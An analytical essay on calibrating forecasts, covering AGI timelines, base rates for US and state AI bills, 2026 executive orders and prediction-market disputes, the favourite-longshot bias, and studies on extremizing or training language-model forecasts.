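A forecast of when something will happen gives a probability for every possible deadline. If none of those probabilities can be below 5 percent, the forecast must give the event at least a 5 percent chance of happening by tomorrow. A forecaster who gave the event a 5 percent chance each day would be implying a 51 percent chance that it happens within two weeks.

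A better way to allow for surprises is to spread the probability more widely over time. Suppose the logarithm of the number of years until an event follows a bell curve. The chance that it happens within t years is

Φ((ln t − ln m)/σ),

where m is the median number of years, σ is the spread, and Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the forecaster has been too confident, the correction is to raise σ. If events keep arriving too early, it is to lower m.

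The median expert on the panel gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, the experts expect it around 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. A bell curve with m = 24 years and σ = 0.8 roughly matches these dates. The table leaves out the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

| Deadline | Original | 5 percent floor | Half as much spread again (σ = 1.2) | Median halved (m = 12) |
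|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow | about 0 | 5 percent | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 year | 0.004 percent | 5 percent | 0.4 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 4 years | 1.3 percent | 5 percent | 6.8 percent | 8.5 percent |
| 10 years | 14 percent | 14 percent | 23 percent | 41 percent |
| 24 years | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent | 81 percent |
| 50 years | 82 percent | 82 percent | 73 percent | 96 percent |

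The wider curve gives a 6.8 percent chance of AGI within four years but still makes AGI tomorrow implausible. It also makes a very late arrival more likely, which is appropriate if the forecaster's only mistake was overconfidence about the date. Halving the median raises the probability that AGI arrives by any given deadline, which is appropriate only if the forecaster has been predicting dates that are too late.

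The two corrections give similar answers for the next four years, so we can't tell from a few early surprises which one is right. The forecaster also needs to check whether events expected soon have failed to happen. Cotra judged in August 2026 that AI was reaching the chosen milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than forecast, but didn't think this justified mechanically raising the probability of much more extreme ones. The milestones were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

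## Do AI policy forecasts need different treatment?

The safer guess on AI policy is that nothing will change before the deadline, even though forecasters have often underestimated AI. A bill has to get through several steps, and failing at any one of them stops it. But a president or governor can sometimes create or end a policy alone within hours, and people may then disagree about whether the result matches the forecast question. Counting how often similar proposals succeed is a better start than applying a 5 percent floor or shrinking toward 50 percent, neither of which accounts for any of this.

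### How often do bills become law?

Rogers (2025), writing for the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, counted 19,316 measures introduced in the US Congress in 2023 and 2024, of which 636 (3.3 percent) passed. Passing is a looser standard than becoming law, and only 274 measures, or 1.4 percent of Rogers' total, became law, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. For 2025, Rogers found a success rate of 2.3 percent, but a large share of the successes were ceremonial.

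State bills about AI become law more often, though trackers differ in which bills they count. FPF's *The State of State AI*, from a data privacy think tank, covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. MultiState counts bills more broadly, in *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* for 2024 and *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* for 2025. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* gives the number of bills introduced in 2026. The numbers of laws in the last three rows of the table come from Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Two of those rows combine his count with someone else's, so their percentages are rough.

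| Bills | Introduced | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measures in Congress, 2023–24 | 19,316 | 274 | 1.4 percent |
| State AI bills, 2024 | 694 | 90 | 13 percent |
| State AI bills affecting companies, 2025 | 210 | 20 | 9.5 percent |
| All state AI bills, 2025 | 1,200 | 159 | 13 percent |
| All state AI bills, 2026, up to July 1 | over 1,500 | 109 | about 7 percent |
| State bills on companion chatbots, 2026, up to July 1 | over 100 | 14 | under 14 percent |

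The share for 2026 will rise, since some legislatures were still in session and states passed 38 AI laws in the second half of 2025. The rate also varies between states. AEI, another think tank, found that in 2025 Texas enacted more than a quarter of its 41 bills on the most common AI topics, while New York considered 76 and passed relatively few.

A particular bill is much less likely to pass than at least one of many bills. In 2025 the average state considered about 24 AI bills. If each bill had an independent 13 percent chance of passing, 97 percent of states would have passed at least one. The actual share was 92 percent, or 46 of the 50 states. So a forecaster needs to check whether a question is about one bill or any law on the subject.

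### A bill's chances at each stage

Suppose a member of the House of Representatives introduces a bill on AI safety. Its chance of becoming law starts at about 1.4 percent. Brookings (2017) reports that the House passed 11.3 percent of its bills in 2013–14 and 13.5 percent in 2015–16, or about 12 percent. A bill can't become law without passing the House, so the chance of a law once the House has passed it is

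1.4 / 12 ≈ 12 percent.

This is a rough figure, because the two rates come from different Congresses and the first includes Senate bills.

Suppose the Senate passes the bill too, and presidents sign 95 percent of the bills that get this far. Then the president threatens a veto. If a threat is ten times as likely before a veto as before a signature, the odds that the bill becomes law fall from 19:1 to 1.9:1, and the probability falls from 95 to 66 percent.

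| Stage | Probability of becoming law | With a cap at 5 and 95 percent | Shrunk toward 50 percent, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 1.4 percent | 5 | 11 |
| Passed the House | 12 percent | 12 | 27 |
| Passed both chambers | 95 percent | 95 | 81 |
| President threatens a veto | 66 percent | 66 | 58 |

The cap matters only for new bills, where it more than triples the probability. Someone who applied it to 100 new bills would expect five to become law instead of one or two, and Ben, who shrinks toward 50 percent, would expect eleven. Forecasters who doubt their own judgment should instead shrink toward the rate for bills at the same stage. If they give a bill that has passed the House a 30 percent chance, and the rate for such bills is 12 percent, moving halfway to that rate in log-odds gives 19 percent.

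Bills that attract forecasting questions probably have more support than most, so their chances may start above 1.4 percent. But forecasters still give very low probabilities when little time is left. With 25 days left in 2025, the consensus forecast in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 1 percent chance that Congress would pass a law regulating AI before the year ended. Raising such forecasts to a 5 percent floor would improve their Brier score only if the events happened more than 3 percent of the time, the break-even rate worked out earlier.

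California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, shows how much the last stage can depend on one person. After the legislature passed it, a commenter in *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* cited a 15 percent base rate for vetoes, which implies an 85 percent chance of the bill becoming law. Another replied that Governor Gavin Newsom wanted to be president and would personally get the blame for not vetoing it. On September 20, traders in *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047* on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave the bill a 26 percent chance.

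A base rate is a poor target for shrinking a forecast when there is strong evidence about the person deciding. Going from the 85 percent base rate for signing to the traders' 26 percent takes evidence about 16 times as likely before a veto as before a signature. The traders were right to move a long way. Newsom vetoed the bill, although KQED reports that he signed 17 narrower AI bills that year. Shrinking the traders' forecast halfway back to the base rate, in log odds, would have given 59 percent.

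### When one person can change course

In early May 2026, newspapers reported that the White House was considering an order to review AI models before their release. Octagon's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models* (2026) reports that the price of a contract on such an order before 2027 rose from 37 to 66 percent on May 5 and fell to 48 percent the next day. On May 21, President Trump cancelled a planned order hours before the signing ceremony, after Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks intervened (X-Risk Daily's *Trump abruptly cancels AI safety executive order* (2026)). He signed a similar order on June 2, though it wasn't immediately clear how much the two differed (Fortune 2026).

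This weakens the usual case for extremizing an average, which relies on forecasters having different pieces of evidence. On May 20, even the officials who had worked on the order probably didn't know that Trump would cancel it. If nobody has the missing evidence, an average of 70 percent may be right. Extremizing makes more sense for a vote in Congress, because different people may know how different members plan to vote.

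Extremizing can also distort forecasts with several deadlines. On May 9, the market gave an order an 18 percent chance before June, 38 percent before July and 55 percent before 2027. These prices imply a 20 percent chance of an order in June and a 17 percent chance from July through December. Carla's factor of 1.73 changes the three prices to 7, 30 and 59 percent, which imply a 23 percent chance in June and a 29 percent chance from July through December. The chance for July through December rises by about two thirds without any new evidence about those months.

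Trump signed the order two days after the first deadline. A forecaster who expected an order in late May was nearly right, but would have scored worse on the contract for that deadline than someone who expected no order at all.

Even after a bill is enacted, the rules companies will face may change. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and Brennen reports that legislators have since scaled it back significantly. Forecasting whether a rule will be in force by some date therefore involves one more stage than forecasting whether the bill will pass.

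### One order, two questions

The June order asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, but it doesn't compel them (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Michigan Public's headline was *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), so someone who read only headlines might think the order settled any question about AI safety orders.

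One such question, from the 2026 forecasting contest that the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX) runs with Metaculus, is whether the US will enact an AI safety statute or executive order in 2026. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* repeats the terms. The law or order must impose at least one new safety requirement on a private developer or deployer because of a model's general capability rather than a particular use. A voluntary review doesn't seem to qualify.

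Metaculus evidently hadn't counted the "watered down" order by late July. Its question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* was still open, with 820 forecasters and a probability of 21 percent, and the page listed the order as a reason for a lower probability.

In May, one Manifold trader used a language model to update an old estimate of 12 percent and got 45 percent, partly because the order then under discussion would have made safety reviews mandatory. The final order didn't include that requirement. As with the Millennium Problems, forecasting the event and the formal terms separately would have helped. For example, a 60 percent chance of an order and a 40 percent chance that it would bind companies if issued give a 24 percent chance of a binding order.

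A Polymarket contract on the same order had looser terms. It required an executive action that "creates, authorizes, or directs" a federal review process for new models, and didn't say whether companies had to take part. According to Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by June 30* (2026), the price was about 19 cents at one point on May 31, reached 94 cents on the day of the order and was 60 cents two days later. Trading was thin and the price was volatile, but everyone could read the order by June 4, so most of the remaining uncertainty must have been about whether it met the contract's terms. Orrery had rated the risk of a disputed resolution as low.

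If 60 cents was a fair price, the chance of an unfavourable reading was about 40 percent, far above the error rates of a few percent in the earlier formula for resolution errors. Extremizing the price to 67 percent wouldn't help, because traders could all see the text and disagreed about what it meant. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* shows why both readings were reasonable. The government gained a formal way to review models, but companies could still choose whether to participate.

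Much larger contracts have the same problem. In June 2026, traders disputed whether a memorandum between the US and Iran met the terms of a Polymarket contract on a permanent peace deal. The contract had attracted more than $120 million in trades (The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*). Holders of a cryptocurrency token vote to settle such disputes.

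On September 29, 2026, Trump signed another order on AI, which replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The change applies to official documents and communications, and technology companies signed a separate accord (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). At the event, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The new term requires nothing of developers, and the accord is voluntary, so neither seems to meet the terms of the ACX question.

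That question runs until December 31. If the 21 percent in late July was right and the chance per day stayed the same, the probability would be about 4 percent on December 5 and 1 percent with a week to go. A forecaster who never goes below 5 percent would be too high on both dates.

### Four forecasts and their outcomes

The next table compares some dated forecasts with what happened. It includes SB 1047 because that was the most prominent AI bill of 2024, and uses a forecast from ten days before the governor's deadline. It includes the repeal of President Biden's 2023 order on AI as an example of a change that did happen, with a forecast from Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), which had 31 forecasters. The review order appears twice because it had deadlines both before and after the signing.

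| Event | Date of forecast | Forecast | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | September 20, 2024 | 26 percent | No |
| A president revokes or materially amends Biden's AI order before November 2028 | Before January 20, 2025 | 89 percent | Yes |
| Trump orders a review of AI models before June 2026 | May 9, 2026 | 18 percent | No |
| Trump orders a review of AI models before July 2026 | May 9, 2026 | 38 percent | Yes, if a voluntary review counts |

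Two other prominent events are missing because there is no dated forecast to score. One is the order of September 29, which few people would have thought to ask about in advance. The other is the Senate's rejection in 2025 of a proposal by Republican senators to include a moratorium on state AI laws in a budget package. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* explains that a new moratorium outside the budget process would need votes from seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, and considers the idea most likely to fail.

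The average Brier score on the three clear cases is 0.037. Pushing the forecasts away from 50 percent with a factor of 1.73 improves the score to 0.008, and shrinking them toward 50 percent with a factor of 0.5 worsens it to 0.103. Capping them at 5 and 95 percent doesn't change the score.

The fourth case can reverse the result for extremizing.

| Adjustment | Average Brier score if a voluntary review counts | If it doesn't |
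|---|---|---|
| None, or a cap at 5 and 95 percent | 0.124 | 0.064 |
| Extremizing away from 50 percent, d = 1.73 | 0.129 | 0.029 |
| Shrinking toward 50 percent, d = 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.125 |

These four forecasts are only an illustration, since they were hand-picked and two are about the same order. But they show that how one word is interpreted can matter more than which formula is used.

### Do prediction markets overprice unlikely events?

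Bettors have long lost more on unlikely outcomes than on likely ones, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. If policy contracts show the same pattern, those on unlikely outcomes are overpriced, and extremizing could help. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for the bias in 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned if held until the question resolved.

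| Contracts and weighting | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| All, each contract counts equally | −6.3 percent | +0.3 percent |
| All, weighted by money spent | −19.3 percent | +0.8 percent |
| All, each event counts equally | +4.1 percent | +0.4 percent |
| Politics, each contract counts equally | −16.3 percent | +1.0 percent |
| Politics, weighted by money spent | −46 percent | +1.4 percent |
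| Technology, each contract counts equally | −20.7 percent | +0.8 percent |
| Technology, weighted by money spent | −18.9 percent | +0.8 percent |

The overall loss on unlikely outcomes becomes a gain when each event counts equally. A single event, such as an election, can have dozens of contracts, and events with many contracts tended to have worse returns on unlikely outcomes. The loss weighted by money is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from −47 to +8 percent. The evidence of a loss is stronger for politics, where both estimates are clearly different from zero.

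These percentages make the errors in probability look larger than they are. Weighted by money, purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 percent, but the average error was only 0.23 percentage points. These figures imply an average price of about 1.2 cents for contracts that paid off about 1 percent of the time. Raising such prices to a 5 percent floor would make them far less accurate. When each contract counts equally, they paid off slightly more often than their prices implied, by 0.24 points. The average return was still negative because a small error is a large share of a very low price.

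The returns give a rough idea of how much extremizing political prices might need. If the average loss applied to a contract at 5 cents, the event would happen 4.2 percent of the time using the smaller loss and 2.7 percent using the larger one. Extremizing factors of about 1.06 and 1.2 would move the price to those frequencies. Carla's factor of 1.73 would lower it to 0.6 percent, which improves the expected Brier score only if the true frequency is below 2.8 percent. Her factor would therefore worsen the expected score if the true frequency were 4.2 percent and barely improve it if the frequency were 2.7 percent.

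Even these small factors may be too high for a 5-cent contract if most of the losses came from contracts at 1 or 2 cents. The politics category also includes elections, and contracts on AI legislation may behave differently from election contracts.

Extremizing may help in the middle of the scale too. Across all categories, with each contract counting equally, buyers lost money at most prices below 50 cents and made money above 50 cents. The losses were largest around 20 to 25 cents, and the gains were largest around 60 cents.

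The bias may also depend on how long a contract has left to run. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites earlier work by Page and Clemen, who found that calibration changes with the price and the time to settlement. One possible reason is the cost of tying up money. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents but the event has a 2 percent chance. Betting against it costs 95 cents and pays $1 with a probability of 98 percent, an average gain of 3.2 percent. That is attractive if the question resolves next month, but if it resolves in a year, a savings account paying 4 percent is better, so the contract's price may stay too high.

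Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's results count somewhat against this explanation. For some events, Polymarket lets traders use the same money to back bets against several outcomes. This makes betting against longshots cheaper, but the losses on longshots were no smaller in those events. They also found losses in markets without reported fees and among experienced traders. The bias isn't limited to Polymarket, since they cite a 2026 study by Bürgi and colleagues that found it on Kalshi, another prediction market.

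For a political contract at 5 cents, the data support a small correction at most. A factor of 1.1 would lower the probability from 5 to 3.8 percent, and a careful reading of the contract's terms could easily change the estimate by more.

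## Should forecasts made by AI models be pushed outward?

Pushing every AI model's forecasts away from 50 percent by a fixed factor (extremizing) is a bad default. A factor of 1.73 improved one model's forecasts in a 2025 study and worsened another's in a 2026 study. The first study extremized averages of ten runs, while the second apparently extremized single runs, which are noisier. Other models overestimated the probability of events that rarely happened, and extremizing doesn't fix that.

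### Why a language model might hedge

In *AIA Forecaster*, researchers at AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater, argue that language models' forecasts stay too close to 50 percent. A model may forecast 60 percent when the right answer is 85 percent, or 95 percent when the outcome is certain. The researchers suspect this comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. If people prefer cautious answers, a model could learn to make cautious forecasts too. Rewording the model's instructions did little to prevent this.

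Two examples come from OpenAI's model o3. In one, the model had to forecast whether a swimmer would still hold a world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, and the model estimated a 0.13 percent chance per week that someone would break it. That implies a 99.4 percent chance of the record lasting the month, but its forecast was 97 percent, to allow for a major competition and other unknowns. Extremizing that forecast by 1.73 gives 99.8 percent, which is closer to 99.4.

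The second example is less convincing. The model forecast a 60 percent chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month, and its answer included the fact that the index had risen in about 61 percent of past months. The index did rise, but 60 percent was a reasonable forecast given that base rate. Extremizing would raise it to 67 percent, which improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance is above about 63 percent.

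Models can also be far too confident. In August 2025 the researchers ran their system on live prediction-market questions, 64 of which soon closed. On those, its Brier score was 0.100 with web search but 0.361 without it, which is much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. Without recent news, the system must have made many confident forecasts that were wrong, and pushing those further from 50 percent would have made them worse.

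### What averaging several runs does

A language model usually gives a slightly different forecast each time it answers the same question, partly because its searches differ. Averaging the runs cancels much of this noise, but it can't remove hedging that all the runs share. If every run gives 60 percent when the right answer is 85 percent, the average is also 60 percent.

Averaging can also add to the hedging when runs find different evidence, because each run leaves out what the others found, as happens with people who forecast separately. Failed runs can have a similar effect. The agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* counts each one as a forecast of 50 percent. If four runs give 95 percent and the fifth fails, the average drops to 86 percent. Averaging log-odds instead gives 91 percent.

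An average may therefore need extremizing even if the individual runs don't. Suppose the right answer is 80 percent, and two runs say 86 and 45 percent. Their average is 65.5 percent, and extremizing it by a factor of 1.73 raises it to 75, closer to 80. Applying the same factor to each run separately gives 96 and 41 percent, both further from 80 than before.

Extremizing the average still fails if most runs miss the decisive evidence. On one question, the agent's five runs gave an average chance of 57 percent that the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One run gave 28 percent because it had worked out that the site used fixed map images that were slow to update. The other four missed this, and the site didn't make the change in time. Extremizing would have raised the average to 62 percent.

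### One factor, two results

Both AIA Labs studies used ForecastBench, a benchmark that combines questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites with questions about published data, such as whether a share price will be higher on a given date. The second study, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, was a collaboration with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

| | November 2025 study | November 2026 study |
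|---|---|---|
| Model | o3, with web search | GPT-5.1, with web search |
| Questions | 498, from July 2024 | 1,587, from May to July 2026 |
| Weighting | Every question counts equally | 243 market questions count for half, 1,344 data questions for the other half |
| Brier score of a single run | 0.1182 | 0.1517 |
| Brier score of the ten-run average | 0.1140 | 0.1417 |
| What the researchers extremized | The ten-run average | Apparently the single run |
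| Brier score after extremizing, d = 1.73 | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |

In the 2025 study, most of the improvement came from forecasts between 60 and 80 percent, followed by those between 20 and 40 percent. The best factor in hindsight was 2.27, but the researchers used 1.73 to avoid fitting the factor to their test questions. When they instead fitted Platt scaling to an older set of questions, the score was 0.1104, which kept just over half of the improvement.

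Extremizing may not explain all of the improvement. The complete system also has a supervising model, which runs further searches to settle disagreements between the runs. That step alone brought the score to 0.1125, and the complete system scored 0.1076, the same as the extremized average. Either the supervisor added nothing once the forecasts had been extremized, or it accounts for part of the gain.

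Training that makes models cautious can't be the whole explanation either. The researchers also extremized the median forecasts of human superforecasters on the same questions, and the best factor was 1.72. Something about the questions, or about combining several forecasts, seems to have made extremizing useful for people too.

An appendix to the 2026 study describes the extremized forecasts as averages. But those forecasts scored 0.1517 before extremizing, which is the score of single runs, while the ten-run average scored 0.1417. The researchers therefore probably extremized single runs, and the paper gives no score for an extremized ten-run average.

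They also tried several kinds of shrinking. For each question, they generated about six related ones, such as its opposite or a version with a higher threshold, and had the model forecast all of them.

| Change to the single-run forecast | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Shrinking toward the average of the related forecasts, more for questions on which runs disagreed | −1.6 percent |
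| Shrinking toward that average, by the same share for all related questions | −0.9 percent |
| The same, but in log-odds | +2.3 percent |
| Shrinking every forecast toward zero | −1.2 percent |
| Extremizing away from 50 percent, d = 1.73 | +1.7 percent |
| Averaging ten runs | −6.6 percent |

None of these methods shrinks forecasts toward 50 percent or a base rate. The average forecast across a question and its related versions isn't a base rate, since the forecasts for a question and its opposite should always average 50 percent. The small gain from shrinking toward zero suggests that the forecasts were slightly too high overall. The researchers compared each method with their own, not with the unadjusted forecasts, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

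### Why the results might differ

Neither paper explains the reversal, so the cause has to be inferred. It is probably noise between runs, which extremizing a single run magnifies. The difference between the scores of a single run and a ten-run average should be about nine tenths of the variance between runs. This implies that single runs typically differed from their average by about 7 percentage points for o3 and 10.5 for GPT-5.1, so the variance was more than twice as large for GPT-5.1.

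GPT-5.1's contradictory forecasts support the same conclusion. Its probabilities for a question and its opposite should add up to 100 percent, but the sum was typically off by 22 percentage points. Averaging ten runs reduced this error to 11 points, while extremizing single runs raised it to 27.

The mix of questions could also explain some of the difference. Only 76 of the 498 questions in the 2025 study came from prediction markets, but market questions made up half of the 2026 score. Answers leaked through searches could be another cause. The researchers estimate that 1.65 percent of search results in the 2025 study contained information from after the forecast date. If a model has seen the answer and still forecasts only 90 percent, extremizing will improve the forecast. The 2026 study also restricted searches by date, so it isn't clear that leaks were less common there.

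The instructions are a less likely cause. In the 2026 study, GPT-5.1 was told that its score would penalize overconfidence. If that had any effect, it should have encouraged hedging and made extremizing more useful.

A better test would extremize both the single runs and the ten-run average of the same model on the same questions. For now, the two studies support extremizing some averages but not single runs.

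The 2026 study also found that the reasons behind forecasts can be more useful than a formula. Its main method, which reconciles related forecasts, improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent when given the reasoning behind them and by 2.7 percent without it. But averaging ten runs improved the score by 6.6 percent, and the main method's advantage over averaging could have been due to chance.

### An agent that needed no shrinking

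Kevin Murphy, who built the agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested whether disagreement between runs is a reason to shrink. The method averages the log-odds of five runs and multiplies the result by

max(f, 1 − c × s),

where s is the standard deviation of the runs' log-odds. The constants f and c control how much the method shrinks toward 50 percent when the runs disagree. Murphy chose them by cross-validation, which means fitting them to all the questions except one, testing them on that one, and repeating this for every question. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best multiplier was 1, or no shrinking.

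This doesn't show that the forecasts were extreme enough, because the formula can't produce a multiplier above 1, so cross-validation could not have chosen extremizing. Platt scaling can move forecasts in either direction, and it gave no clear improvement for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison may even favour Platt scaling, because the data used to fit it could include the same question with a different deadline.

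In preliminary tests, another model, Kimi K2.5, did benefit. Murphy measured this with the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √(average Brier score)), on which higher is better. A rise from 70 to 71 means the Brier score fell from 0.090 to 0.084.

| Calibration method for Kimi K2.5 | Gain when the model saw market prices | Gain when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.72 points | 1.48 points |
| Platt scaling with a separate intercept for each source | 0.98 points | 1.80 points |

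The gains were smaller when the model was given market prices, probably because the prices had already corrected some of its errors. Extremizing a forecast that closely follows a price requires as much caution as extremizing the price itself.

Changes to an agent can alter how much its forecasts need adjusting. Murphy's agent keeps a running summary of its evidence and its current probability. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding this summary reduced the typical spread between runs on market questions from 9.4 to 3.0 percentage points. An adjustment factor fitted to the agent without the summary could easily be wrong once the summary is added.

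### When forecasts are too high

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Platt scaling, fitted to earlier questions, improved the Brier scores of all seven. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 0.146 to 0.129.

Their formula differs from the usual one because it uses the probability itself instead of its log-odds:

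logit(new p) = A × p + B.

The paper doesn't report A and B, but other results suggest that the correction mainly moved high forecasts inward and down. Dai and colleagues describe the original forecasts as overconfident. Only 17 percent of the events happened, so a forecast of 17 percent for every question would have scored 0.141, slightly better than Claude's 0.146.

The correction also raised the share of Claude's forecasts on the right side of 50 percent from 79.9 to 82.7 percent. This required moving some forecasts across 50 percent, which extremizing cannot do. They most likely crossed from above, since so few events happened.

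The effect on low forecasts is less clear. For example, if A were 4 and B were −3, the formula would turn 90 percent into 65, 50 into 27 and 10 into 7. The first two forecasts would move toward the base rate of 17 percent, but the third would move away from it.

However, when Dai and colleagues applied the correction to forecasts on 3,208 Kalshi questions, the Brier score of another model, Qwen3-32B, worsened from 0.238 to 0.251. One possible reason is that more of the Kalshi events happened, so a correction that lowered forecasts lowered them too much.

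The researchers' own method, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, can treat each question differently. A small language model takes the question and the first forecast and produces a distribution over possible probabilities, whose average is the new forecast. The researchers trained this model on past outcomes and on the spread of human forecasts of the same events. The method improved Claude's score to 0.125, slightly better than Platt scaling, and Qwen3-32B's score on the Kalshi questions to 0.228.

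One robustness check shows how extremizing can look better than it is. The researchers deliberately distorted the human forecasts used for training by moving them 1.5 times as far from 50 percent, and Claude's score after calibration improved from 0.126 to 0.125. Lowering all the human forecasts by 10 percentage points had the same effect. The researchers attribute this to the fact that most of the test events didn't happen, so any change that lowers most forecasts tends to help.

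### Training with different scores

A developer can also improve calibration during training instead of adjusting forecasts afterwards. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, rewarding each version with a different proper score. The model produced eight answers to each question, and training made answers like the better-scoring ones more likely.

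All five scores reward honest forecasts, but they give different weight to different improvements. When an event happens, raising its forecast from 50 to 80 percent improves the log score about twice as much as raising it from 80 to 99. The first improvement is about five times as large as the second under the Brier score, and about 270 times as large under Beta(8,8), a score that gives most weight to errors near 50 percent. Training on Beta(8,8) therefore does little to teach a model to distinguish 80 percent from 99.

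The researchers tested each version on 965 other questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies after the forecasts are sorted into ten groups.

| Score used in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0.1861 | 11.0 points |
| Log | 0.1653 | 4.3 points |
| Beta(2,8), with more weight on low probabilities | 0.1677 | 4.5 points |
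| Spherical, another standard proper score | 0.1680 | 5.4 points |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 5.7 points |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 9.5 points |

Training with the log score produced the best calibration, while Beta(8,8) improved calibration only slightly. The trained versions gave low probabilities much more often than the original model. Only 28.5 percent of the test events happened, so the training may have corrected forecasts that were too high as well as ones that were too cautious.

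The log-trained version also had the least noise, and the Brier-trained version seemed to gain the most information. Turtel and colleagues suggest that a less noisy model is better if users rely on a single run, but a noisier one can still be a good choice if they average several runs.

The differences between scores are uncertain because the main comparison trained only one version with each score. When the researchers repeated the training three times for the log and Brier scores, small differences in accuracy varied between repetitions, but the contrast between lower noise and more information remained. The versions also used different amounts of computation, and the Beta(8,8) version's answers were about seven times as long as the spherical version's.

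### How AI forecasters compare with people

Extremizing can change whether an AI system appears to beat human forecasters. In the 2025 AIA Labs study, the superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.1110. The AI system's ten-run average scored worse, at 0.1140, but the complete system, which includes extremizing, scored better, at 0.1076. That lead over the superforecasters was small enough to be due to chance. A fair comparison would extremize the human forecasts too. When the researchers did this, their system stayed ahead, even when they chose the best extremizing factor for the superforecasters.

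The same system did worse than prediction markets on a harder set of 1,610 questions, scoring 0.1258 compared with 0.1106 for the market price.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reproduces ForecastBench's public leaderboard from April 20, 2026, where superforecasters were also ahead. Their median had a difficulty-adjusted Brier Index of 70.9, compared with 67.9 for the best AI system, which could see crowd forecasts. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the ranking may have changed.

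In the study by Dai and colleagues, human crowds had a Brier score of 0.061, much better than Claude's 0.125 after the best calibration. But the human forecasts from Polymarket came from prices over a period of trading, so they could reflect news that appeared after a question opened, which may exaggerate the human advantage.

None of these studies reports how an adjustment performed on questions about AI alone. The harder AIA Labs set included questions about AI and technology, but the study combines them with questions about politics and economics. Dai and colleagues collected 11,355 questions, 489 of them about science and technology, but don't give separate scores for those 489.

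AI questions may need different treatment because a model's knowledge of AI can quickly become outdated. Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data ended in January 2025, but Murphy tested it on questions from October and November 2025, so it had to search for what had happened in between. If a model's forecasts are too low because it missed recent progress, searching for the latest results would correct the cause, whereas extremizing would make any forecast that was already below 50 percent even lower.
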